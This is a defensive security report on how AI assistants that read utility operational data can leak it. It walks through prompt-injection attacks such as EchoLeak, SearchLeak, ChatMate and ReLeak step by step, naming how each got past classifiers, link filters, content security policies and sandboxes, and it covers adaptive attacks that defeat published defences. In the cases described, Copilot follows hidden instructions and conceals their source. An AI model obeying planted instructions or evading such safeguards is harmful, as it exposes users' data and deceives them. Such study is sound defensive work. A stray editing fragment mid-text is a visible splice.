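# AI systems and sensitive operational data: leaks, software backdoors and the limits of vulnerability scanning

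## What operational data is and where an AI system exposes it

Operational data is information about how an organisation's systems run. It includes network diagrams, sensor histories, maintenance records, configurations and credentials (the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in). Power companies, hospitals and railways all hold such data, usually scattered across ticket systems, shared drives, engineers' laptops and suppliers' machines. Many organisations now let AI systems read it so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language and get answers drawn from thousands of documents. This brings together data that used to be stored separately and passes it through software that the organisation mostly did not write.

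Much of the data describes operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and signals. A fault in OT can burst a pipe or injure someone, so the field has its own security guidance. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance notes that AI models need good sensor data, and that attackers can use a centralised collection of this data to damage the plant in a more targeted way. This warning is a single sentence in a table, with no supporting case. Two related documents explain the reasoning more fully, and several recent break-ins are relevant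 to it.

### What a collection gives an attacker

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the term "data aggregation risk" for the risk that someone who holds several pieces of information can develop capabilities that no single piece would allow (NCSC-UK, 2025). Suppose a maintenance ticket mentions a controller still running old software. A network diagram shows where the controller sits in the network and which machines it can reach. A year of sensor readings shows the hours at which a storage tank runs lowest. A person with all three knows which device is weak, where it is and when its failure would do the most harm.

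NCSC-UK uses "operational data" to mean sensor readings, logs, alerts and the analyses engineers derive from them, and lists diagrams, credentials and risk assessments separately. This report counts those as operational data too, because an AI assistant often reads all of these through one search box.

The most valuable operational data stays useful to an attacker for years. *Principles of operational technology cyber security* (ASD's ACSC, 2024) gives the example of knowing that address 1250 on a control network is a circuit breaker. Such facts are unlikely to change in five years and may hold for 20 or more, which gives an attacker time to build and test malware for one particular site. Voltage or pressure readings lose their value sooner, but they still reveal what an organisation or its customers are doing. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that training a model on such readings can keep them useful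 for longer, because the model may store them in statistical form.

Attackers collect this material. In *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, CISA, NSA and FBI assess that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, was establishing itself on the office networks of infrastructure operators so that it could disrupt or destroy services in a future crisis. According to a passage of the advisory quoted by The Record, the group stole zipped files containing diagrams and documentation on relays, switchgear and SCADA systems (supervisory control and data acquisition, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant). Incident responders observed the theft, and the agencies inferred its purpose. Their inference is plausible, since a foreign state has few other uses for switchgear diagrams.

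A supplier can also hold operational data about its customers. In August 2026 a ransomware group posted what it said were nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a small Kansas maker of controllers for wastewater plants. CNA, in *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny*, reported that a list of the files referred to customers, including a US military facility, and to product diagrams. A co-owner said the files contained no passwords or credentials. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne said their release did not mean anyone had broken into a water system, though the information could help hackers in the long term. CNA also reported that the monitoring firm Censys could see roughly 200 of the company's SCADA systems from the internet. An attacker could combine the results of such a scan with the customer names and diagrams.

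The work of reading large document collections once gave them some protection, but that protection may be weakening. *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, published by WaterWorld, summarises industrial security firm Dragos's analysis of an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey region of Mexico. The intruder used commercial language models inside the office network, and one model identified a gateway next to the OT network as a likely critical target without being prompted to look for it. The intruder failed to get into the OT network, and Dragos found no new attack techniques, only faster use of public ones. The case is indirect evidence about documents because the model was sorting through computer systems, but picking out the important item in a large collection takes much the same skill in both cases.

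### OT and the Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which has levels from 0, the physical equipment, to 5, the business offices. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps or valves in response. Homeland Security News Wire compares it to a household thermostat in *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*. A historian is a database that stores measurements, events and alarms over time.

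| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA systems, operator screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment faults |
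| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance forecasts from historian data, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business | Office and business IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models, which estimate a value or flag an anomaly from past measurements, sit mostly at levels 0 to 3. CISA and ASD's ACSC say large language models are typically found at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. This division describes common practice and has exceptions. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection.

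This placement is reassuring for a reader worried about language models controlling valves, but less so for the secrecy of operational data, because the export puts a copy on the less protected side of the boundary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Reference Architecture* notes that historians commonly need to be reachable from the corporate network anyway, since business analysts use them too. According to ASD's ACSC, attackers frequently don't need to enter the better guarded OT systems to get the OT data they want. The agency lists emails, laptops, corporate backups, vendors and consultants among the places to look for stray copies, and an assistant's document store now belongs on that list.

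### One question through an invented water utility

The example used from here on is invented. A water utility gives its staff a language-model assistant that reads maintenance tickets, network diagrams and sensor histories exported from the historian. The assistant runs on the office network and cannot send commands to the plant. A technician asks it why a pump at the north station has stopped twice this week.

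The technician's browser sends the question to a gateway, a program that checks who is asking and manages the traffic with the model. The gateway first searches a retrieval index. To build this index, the utility cut its tickets and the text of its diagrams into short passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The gateway sends the model these passages, the question and some standing instructions on how to answer. The model may then request a tool, which is a function that the gateway runs for it. Here the tool fetches the pump's pressure readings from the export. The model uses the readings to write an answer, and the gateway saves the whole exchange in a log. The gateway and the other programs depend on installed packages, which are code by outside authors.

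| Part | What an intruder could read there | What an intruder could alter there |
|---|---|---|
| User's session | Every answer open to the technician's account | Questions and requests sent in the technician's name |
| Gateway | All questions and answers, the keys to the model, the index and the tools | The standing instructions, or the address to which requests go |
| Retrieval index | Passages from all the documents, in one store | Passages, including text planted for the model to obey (prompt injection) |
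| Model | The question, passages and readings in each request | The model file, and with it the answers |
| Tools | Whatever the tool's login opens | Tickets or other records, if the login permits writing |
| Logs | Months of questions with the passages that answered them | The evidence of an intrusion |
| Installed packages | Anything the program around them can read, keys included | Anything that program can change |

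Some companies run the assistant's model on their own machines, and others send each request to a provider, whose staff and systems then become possible readers. The row for installed packages applies either way. A package usually runs with the full rights of the program that loads it, so a small date-formatting library loaded by the gateway can read the same keys as the gateway, even though a data-flow diagram would not normally show the library.

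### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The two right-hand columns of the table correspond to two of the three properties security specialists use to judge a system. The US standards institute NIST defines confidentiality as preserving the restrictions on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. CISA and ASD's ACSC adopt these definitions.

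Attacks on industrial controllers in the United States in 2026 damaged confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA, NSA and others report that intruders disrupted PLCs in several sectors by interfering with project files, which hold a controller's program, and by manipulating the data on operators' screens. Security Affairs, in *Iran-Linked Actors Breach Are Targeting US Water and Energy Control Systems*, adds that they copied project files out and disabled shutdown and alarm functions. Copying the files breaks confidentiality, changing the program or the screen data breaks integrity, and stopping a controller breaks availability.

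OT operators often put availability first, because the water has to keep flowing. For the invented assistant, confidentiality matters more. The technician can search the ticket system by hand during an outage, but a leak of the assistant's index would expose a description of the plant that stays useful for many years. Integrity is harder to rank. NCSC-UK gives the example of a maintenance engineer who misconfigures equipment because someone has changed the stored design. The assistant cannot control a pump, but a false answer from it could lead a technician to make the same kind of mistake.

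### Flaws, backdoors and their catalogue

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or the series of steps that makes use of the flaw. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes: a programmer forgot to check a password, or trusted a file name that came from outside. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden function, placed on purpose, that gives its author access or control. (Engineers sometimes also use the word for an unguarded network connection between two organisations, a looser sense that does not apply here.)

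A vulnerability reported in a published product can receive an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Each entry is identified by a year and a serial number. CVE-2021-44228, for instance, is a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging package that many programs contain. An entry identifies the product and usually the affected versions. It doesn't show whether a particular utility runs that product, or whether an attacker could reach it there.

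Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw, including whether the attack works over a network, needs a login or needs a victim's help, with the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 3.1 gives those three losses equal weight, so a flaw that anyone can easily use over the network without a login scores 7.5 whether it only exposes all of a system's data or only stops the system. If it does both and also lets the attacker change everything, it scores 9.8. In a control room, the two flaws that score 7.5 may pose very different dangers. An owner can adjust for this with optional CVSS measures, but the published score usually leaves them out, so it reflects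 a flaw's severity in general and not the danger to one plant.

### Known flaws, unknown flaws and tampering

A manager who asks whether the utility's assistant is secure could be asking whether it contains a known flaw, whether it contains an unknown flaw, or whether someone has tampered with it. Answering each question takes a different kind of work, and a good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

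To find known flaws, someone lists the installed packages with their versions and compares the list with the catalogue. The result depends on the list being right, and it holds only for the day of the comparison. Unknown flaws aren't in the catalogue, so a person or a program has to look for them by studying the code or trying to break it. A search that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule it out.

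Detecting tampering requires comparing a package with what its makers meant to ship, or data with what the engineers actually wrote. A tampered package may contain no programming mistakes and do exactly what the intruder intended. A check against the vulnerability catalogue will miss such a package until it has been discovered and listed. A package can also arrive exactly as published and still carry a dozen listed vulnerabilities.

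Suppose the utility compares the gateway's packages with the catalogue on Monday and finds no known flaws. On Tuesday a researcher publishes a flaw in one of the packages, so Monday's result is out of date even though the software hasn't changed. On Wednesday an intruder takes over the package author's account and publishes a new version that fixes the flaw but also copies the gateway's keys to a machine abroad. The utility installs this version on Thursday because its rules require it to install updates promptly. On Friday the comparison again finds no known flaws.

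## How hidden instructions make an assistant send data out

An attacker may be able to get the invented utility's network diagrams without tampering with a package or stealing a password. The assistant reads maintenance tickets, and outsiders write some of the text in them, such as a pump supplier's reply to a fault report or a contractor's email that a clerk pastes in. If that text contains an instruction, the model may carry it out. In prompt injection, a language model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text reaches the model through a document, an email or a web page.

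### Why the model has no firm boundary

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. When the technician asks about the pump at the north station, the gateway joins its standing instructions, the question and the retrieved passages into one sequence, and the model computes a likely continuation. Every part of the sequence can affect the result. Developers label the parts and train their models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a retrieved document. This training makes a model less likely to obey a stray sentence in a ticket, but it can't rule this out, because it only creates a tendency in the model, and no separate program checks which sentences the model acts on.

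Databases once had a similar weakness, for which programmers found a dependable fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname, and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers now send the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command. They can also reject any entry that doesn't look like a surname. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, that such checks work poorly for language models because natural language has no fixed format to check against.

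Maintenance tickets normally contain instructions, such as "Shut the isolation valve before restarting", that the assistant should pass on to the technician without acting on them. An instruction aimed at the assistant can look much the same. To tell them apart, the model has to infer who wrote each instruction and for whom, using text that an attacker may have written.

### Three conditions for theft

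text's absence of one, so none needs correcting.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A planted instruction can do only as much damage as the assistant's access allows. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives three conditions that together make theft possible. The system has access to private data, takes in text that an attacker may have written, and has some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone who should not have it.

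The utility's assistant has access to private data by design, and it receives untrusted text in suppliers' emails. It has no tool for sending messages, but data can still get out through the browser in which the technician reads its answers. The browser automatically fetches any image that a page refers to. If an answer contains an image whose web address includes a password, the browser sends the password to whoever runs that address when it requests the image.

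Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft, although a planted instruction could still falsify an answer. The utility can't remove the private data without making the assistant useless. It could keep all outside text out of the retrieval index, but it would lose the suppliers' replies, which are often what a technician is looking for. The remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave, and most of the attacks on Microsoft's assistant used a route that its designers had overlooked or believed was closed.

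### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams and answers questions using the emails, chats and files that its user can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending a single email, and they reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. In Aim Labs' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Itay Ravia (2025) warns that the technique may also work on other chatbots that search documents before they answer. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from public accounts without reproducing it, so some of what they write about Microsoft's filters is inference.

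The email was plain text with no attachment, which gave a spam filter little to catch. Microsoft also ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmless and suspicious, to detect injection attempts. A blunt command to Copilot would have triggered it. The researchers instead worded their email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. A better classifier might have caught this email, but it would have had to recognise a hostile purpose in a polite business request. Reddy and Gujral recommend updating such detectors continuously, since each one covers mainly the wordings its makers have already seen.

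The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question it seemed relevant to. Copilot's search then retrieved the email and placed it in the same sequence of text as the company's internal files. Microsoft had no safeguard at this stage. Reddy and Gujral count the stage as a breach of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They propose answering from internal sources by default and including outside mail only when the user asks for it.

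The paper states that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, but its table of defences marks the rule as failing to stop the automatic theft. The claim in the text is more convincing, because an email that never reaches the model can't instruct it, and the ratings in the table are only theoretical.

Copilot followed the email's instruction, picked out sensitive details and put them in a web address in its answer. It also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee could not see where the answer's odd ending came from. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but missed an alternative form that puts the address on a separate line. The filter would have caught both forms if it had interpreted the answer exactly as the display program does and then removed every address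 outside an approved list. This gap already allowed the attacker to steal data from any employee who clicked the link.

The researchers removed the need for a click by having Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's program tried to load as soon as it displayed the answer. The link filter missed this for the same reason as before. If Microsoft had displayed answers without outside images, the attacker would still have needed a click.

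The attack also had to get past the page's content security policy, a list, set by the website's operator, of the places from which the page may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on Microsoft's list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews from any address named in a request. The browser requested the image through this service, which passed the request, including the stolen text, to the attacker's server. Microsoft could have stopped the automatic version of the attack by removing the service from the list or making it reject unknown addresses. An employee who clicked the link would still have leaked the data, because the policy's image rule covers only what the page loads by itself.

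This attack is called "zero-click" because it works without the victim opening an email or following a link. The victim does have to ask Copilot something, but regular users do that every day.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to take data out of a production AI system. Willison instead treats it as a longer variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim.

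### The same pattern after the fix

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes a three-stage attack on the search function of Copilot Enterprise that could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Text inside the link becomes a request to Copilot, which searches the mailbox for whatever the attacker named.

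SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that a timing flaw in the display let an image planted in the answer load while the answer was still appearing on the screen. The image request went to Bing's image search, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that link filters were less likely to flag the address because it belonged to Microsoft. Keeping outside emails away from the model would not have stopped this attack, because the hostile text arrived as if the user had typed it.

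The ChatMate attack did more than leak data once. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Rubrik hid instructions in a Word document as white text on a white background. When an employee uploaded the document for a routine task, the assistant ran the attacker's code in its sandbox, an isolated environment for calculations and file handling. The code gained higher privileges in the sandbox, used a separate flaw in the cloud system to escape to the underlying server, and opened a two-way channel. The attacker could then use the employee's access to data by sending prompts into the live session and reading the answers.

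Fiehler does not name the product, but HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, a Japanese report on a Rubrik press briefing, identifies it as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the server it ran on did. In the demonstration, the victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document while the attacker asked Copilot to transcribe every document that contained passwords. Rubrik's Ori Lahav said at the briefing that Willison's three conditions also make an assistant useful, and that all three keep growing.

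The CVE catalogue's entry for ChatMate shows how little such an entry may reveal about an AI product. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, an advisory of 9 June 2026, covers a flaw in a cloud service for running software in containers. The flaw, whose severity Microsoft scored at 8.8, let a request reach files outside its permitted folder. The advisory mentions neither Copilot nor prompt injection, so someone who searched the catalogue for flaws in Copilot would probably have missed the entry. It requires customers of the cloud service to install an update, whereas HeadTopics reports that Copilot's customers did not need to do anything.

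On 3 December 2026 Vitaly Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot found by Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks. Each attack started with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian news summary of the research, describes the three routes the data took out. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same routes and patch dates.

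| Attack | Entry point | What the victim does | Exit route | Patched | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Text inside a link to a Microsoft address | Clicks the link | Image request relayed by Bing | By disclosure in June 2026 | SC Media mentions none |
| ChatMate | Hidden text in a Word document | Uploads the document | Sandbox, then the server beneath it | April 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
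| ReLeak, image | Unread email | Asks Copilot a question | Image request relayed by Bing | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, saved file | Unread email | Asks Copilot a question | Link in a saved file, fetched by a Microsoft background process | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, code | Unread email | Asks Copilot a question | Direct request from the code sandbox | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |

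Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. Microsoft issued the ReLeak fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, but Pravda.ru does not specify which date applies to which route. Bing appears as the relay again, so the earlier fix seems to have closed one way of using Bing and left another open. The code route contradicts Microsoft's documentation, which stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

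Other products have also had outbound routes that could leak data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a path to the internet from the isolated environment in which OpenAI's ChatGPT runs code. Willison's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) discusses an AI agent that could email its own user without approval. The message could contain external images, and opening it could leak links from which anyone could download the user's files.

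Patches can also take a long time. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes another Copilot flaw, which the company reported in December 2025 and Microsoft patched on 18 August 2026.

Those who found these flaws all sell security products and gain from alarming findings. Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws in Copilot were real. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody exploited them, because an attack could easily go unnoticed. An EchoLeak victim would have seen at most a broken image, and when Teams or Bing relays a request, the most useful record is probably in Microsoft's logs, which the customer can't see.

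### Filters, closed exits and separated commands

An injection classifier is easy to add and stops crude attempts. Another common measure is to mark outside text with labels and tell the model never to follow instructions between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend both, and cite a technique called Spotlighting for the labels. Both measures still depend on a model handling the attacker's text correctly.

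*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 published defences, including spotlighting, hold up against an attacker who adapts to them. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts a user writes to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing them on a fixed set of known attacks.

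Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which a program proposed an attack, scored how close it came to working, and altered the promising attempts for the next round. They ran it with several optimisation methods, including reinforcement learning, and also had people attack the defences by hand. Most of the 12 defences failed against more than 90% of the attacks.

The attackers in that study had many attempts and saw the results, whereas a stranger who emails the utility usually gets no reply from its assistant and has no feedback to work from. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a stranger's first email would succeed. It does undermine the near-zero rates in the original papers, which mostly came from testing the defences against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. The 2026 discoveries in Copilot are consistent with this, since researchers made them after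 its maker had already patched it against the same general method.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. Reddy and Gujral propose measures including a strict list of addresses from which the page may load material, an internal relay for any permitted image, and a request for the user's consent before the assistant contacts an outside address. But it is difficult to block every route. Microsoft had a content security policy, but a service on the permitted list provided a way around it. Microsoft also had a sandbox without internet access, but the server underneath was online.

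A small organisation may find this easier than Microsoft did, because Copilot has to work with many features that fetch things from the web. The utility's assistant can show plain text without images or clickable links, and the gateway's machine can block all outgoing connections except the one to the model, though this kind of network isolation has its own limits. An attacker would then have to find a flaw in the gateway or the network as well. If there is still a way out for data, narrow permissions reduce what can leave.

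CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tries to restore the separation that protects databases. It uses two language models and an ordinary program that supervises them. Suppose the technician asks the utility's assistant to find the supplier's latest price for a pump seal and add it to the ticket. The steps are these:

1. A planning model sees only the technician's request. It writes a short program: search the supplier's emails, extract the price, write the price into the ticket.
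2. A reading model receives the email and returns the price. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send or change anything.
3. The supervising program runs the steps and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call it checks a rule, for example that text from a network diagram may not go to an outside address.

The hidden instruction can corrupt the price, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with planted injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

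That is a fairly small loss of usefulness, though the benchmark can't measure the work of writing and maintaining rules for a real organisation. The design also works poorly for some requests. If the technician asks the assistant to carry out whatever steps the supplier recommends, the plan has to depend on the email, so the two are no longer separate. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that answers are true. A planted ticket could claim that a vibration alarm on the north pump is harmless, and the reading model might repeat the claim.

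A builder could easily design a supervising program to check only tool calls, but such a program would have let the answer in EchoLeak through. Copilot wrote the answer, and the employee's program sent out the stolen data when it tried to load an image, without Copilot calling a tool. The supervising program also has to apply its rules when an answer is displayed, because displaying it can send data out.

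### How automated probing works

An organisation can test its own assistant before an attacker does, and free tools automate much of the work. Garak, which the chip company Nvidia maintains, sends a model large numbers of prepared attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components for building longer tests, in which a second language model reads each reply and writes the next attempt. Both tools send a probe, which is one attempted attack, and record the response. An automatic judge then decides whether the attack succeeded, and the tool divides successes by attempts to get a success rate.

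A useful test for the utility would be to plant an instruction in a test ticket, then ask an ordinary question that makes the assistant retrieve the ticket. Typing hostile text straight into the chat would bypass the retrieval index, which is where a real attack would probably come from. The utility should also test the complete assistant, including the browser, because a model tested alone can write an image address but nothing will fetch the image.

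The judge may be a search for certain words or another language model told what counts as a success. A word search may count a refusal as a success because the refusal repeats the forbidden phrase. A language model may miss data that the assistant has encoded, and a planted instruction can mislead it because it also reads the attacker's text.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless responses. If the assistant leaks data in two of 1,000 probes, the judge also raises about ten false alarms, and a person has to find the two real leaks among about twelve reports.

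The utility can mostly avoid this problem when it tests for data theft. It puts an invented password in a test document, sets up its own server in place of the attacker's, and counts the attack as successful if the password arrives there. The server has to keep listening after the assistant has answered. In Cato's tests of the saved-file route, Pravda.ru reports, the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, so a test that stopped when the answer was complete would have recorded the attack as a failure.

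### What 1,000 failed probes establish

Suppose the utility runs 1,000 probes and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur in 1,000 tries. Statisticians therefore calculate how high the true rate could be before zero successes would be surprising.

If each probe succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all 1,000 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

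*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If the true success rate were above 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be less than 5%. The utility can therefore take 0.3% as a 95% upper bound on the success rate for probes of this kind. When no probe succeeds, this bound is about 3 divided by the number of probes, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 probes without a success.

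A bound of 0.3% sounds reassuring until one considers how many chances an attacker has. At a success rate of 0.3% per try, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%.

At a success rate of 0.3% per try, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 231 tries. Each try need not be a separate email. One planted ticket that comes up in 20 questions a day gives the attacker 1,000 tries in 50 working days. The true rate may be far below 0.3%, or even zero, but the test can't show this.

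The calculation assumes that the probes are independent, but those in ready-made collections often aren't. If the 1,000 probes consist of ten basic attacks, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the wording has no effect, the utility has in effect run only ten tests. If all ten attacks fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 26%. Judge errors also raise the bound. If the judge notices only four out of five successes, finding none in 1,000 independent probes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.37%.

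The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. The success rate from a test is an average over the probes in the collection, and the attacker has no reason to limit themselves to those probes. Suppose a planted ticket could be worded in a million ways, of which 100 work every time. The average success rate is 0.01%, and if the utility tested 1,000 wordings picked at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding none that work. The attacker needs to find only one of the 100 and can then use it repeatedly.

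Feedback lets attackers find a working attack much faster than random guessing would. Anyone who can get an account with the same commercial assistant can test attacks in private, see which safeguard stopped each one, and change only that part. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak worked this way. They got past the classifier and the link filter, saw the browser block their image, and looked through the permitted addresses until they found the Teams service. A set of general-purpose injection probes run against Copilot in January 2025 could have had a success rate of zero, because none of them would have contained that service's address.

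## Leaks through permissions, logs, model memory and network traffic

An assistant can also disclose operational data when nobody has planted an instruction. It may answer an employee's honest question with a file the employee should not have access to. The gateway or an outside provider may keep a copy of what staff type. A model trained on the utility's records may reproduce them later. Someone watching the network can learn a little even from encrypted traffic.

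### Files that staff could always open

A company's AI assistant usually searches with the access rights of the person asking, as Copilot does. This protects a file only if its permissions are set correctly. People Matters lists common reasons they aren't: outdated sharing settings, public links and groups with too much access.

Suppose an engineer at the invented utility shared a folder of network diagrams with all staff during an outage six years ago and never withdrew the access. A billing clerk could have opened the folder at any time since, but would have had to know it existed. The assistant searches by meaning, so if the clerk just asks why the north station is offline, the answer may include a passage from the diagrams. Michael Bargury of the AI security company Zenity told Fortune, according to People Matters, that designers of permission systems assumed that "adding enough friction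 would deter overly curious humans".

Bargury says he has seen many cases of AI agents revealing information to the wrong employees, but he gives no number, and his company sells protection against such leaks. The story that drew attention to the problem comes from a comic sketch on TikTok, in which Copilot tells an employee that she is about to lose her job. So there is little evidence of how often these leaks happen, but the mechanism is simple enough for any organisation to check for it.

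A retrieval index can make matters worse because the program that builds it has to read every document, so it usually runs under an account with wide access. If the gateway then searches the whole index for everyone, the technician's own permissions no longer limit the results. The gateway has to store each document's access list with its passages and remove forbidden passages before the model receives them. Telling the model to withhold them is less reliable, because the model won't always follow the instruction. The access lists also have to stay current. If the utility removes a contractor from a folder on Monday but the index isn't updated until Friday, the contractor can still get answers from that folder in the meantime.

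A useful test is to log in as the employee with the fewest rights and ask the assistant for passwords, diagrams and risk assessments. Bargury compares closing off individual files to Whac-a-Mole and recommends watching for suspicious retrievals instead. That is reasonable advice for a company with millions of files, but a small utility can close off many of its files by hand, starting with credentials, which belong in a password manager that the assistant cannot search.

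Some organisations add sensitivity labels to documents to tell software how to treat them. In January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential even where customers had set up a data loss prevention policy, according to a Microsoft notice quoted by Windows Central via BleepingComputer. Such policies are meant to keep software from processing or sending sensitive material. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that the fault, tracked as CW1226324, first came to light on 21 January. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began to issue a fix in early February. DIGIT reports that Microsoft later said it had sent a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

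The fault affected users' Drafts and Sent Items. DIGIT reports that inboxes were unaffected, although a thread in Sent Items can include the emails that the user was answering. Because the folders belonged to the person asking, the fault as described did not show one employee's mail to another, but the service did process confidential text that the customer had set it to exclude. A label protects a document only if the program reading the document checks the label correctly. Storing the document where the assistant's account has no access keeps it out of the assistant's answers even if that check fails.

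### Prompts, logs and public chatbots

Several systems can keep copies of the technician's question about the north pump. The gateway's log can hold the full exchange, and an outside provider may keep the same text to investigate abuse or faults. If the request fails, an error-monitoring service may also receive a copy. If a technician pastes in a controller's configuration file to ask why it won't load, any password in the file is then stored in places that the utility's password rules don't cover.

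How long a provider keeps prompts depends on the product and the contract. A provider can apply one set of terms to its free chatbot and another to its business service, make exceptions for abuse reviews or court orders, and change the terms later. The utility has to check the contract for its own account, including who may read stored prompts, whether the provider trains on them, and whether deletion extends to backups. Even if the provider promises to store nothing, the gateway's own log may still contain prompts.

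Deleting the logs immediately would also be a mistake, because investigators need them after an intrusion. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after a few weeks and keep a brief record for a year, showing who asked, when, and which documents the gateway retrieved. The gateway can also remove credentials before it writes to the log. This filter recognises keys with a fixed format but will probably miss a password in the middle of a sentence, so the utility should replace any credential that turns up in a log.

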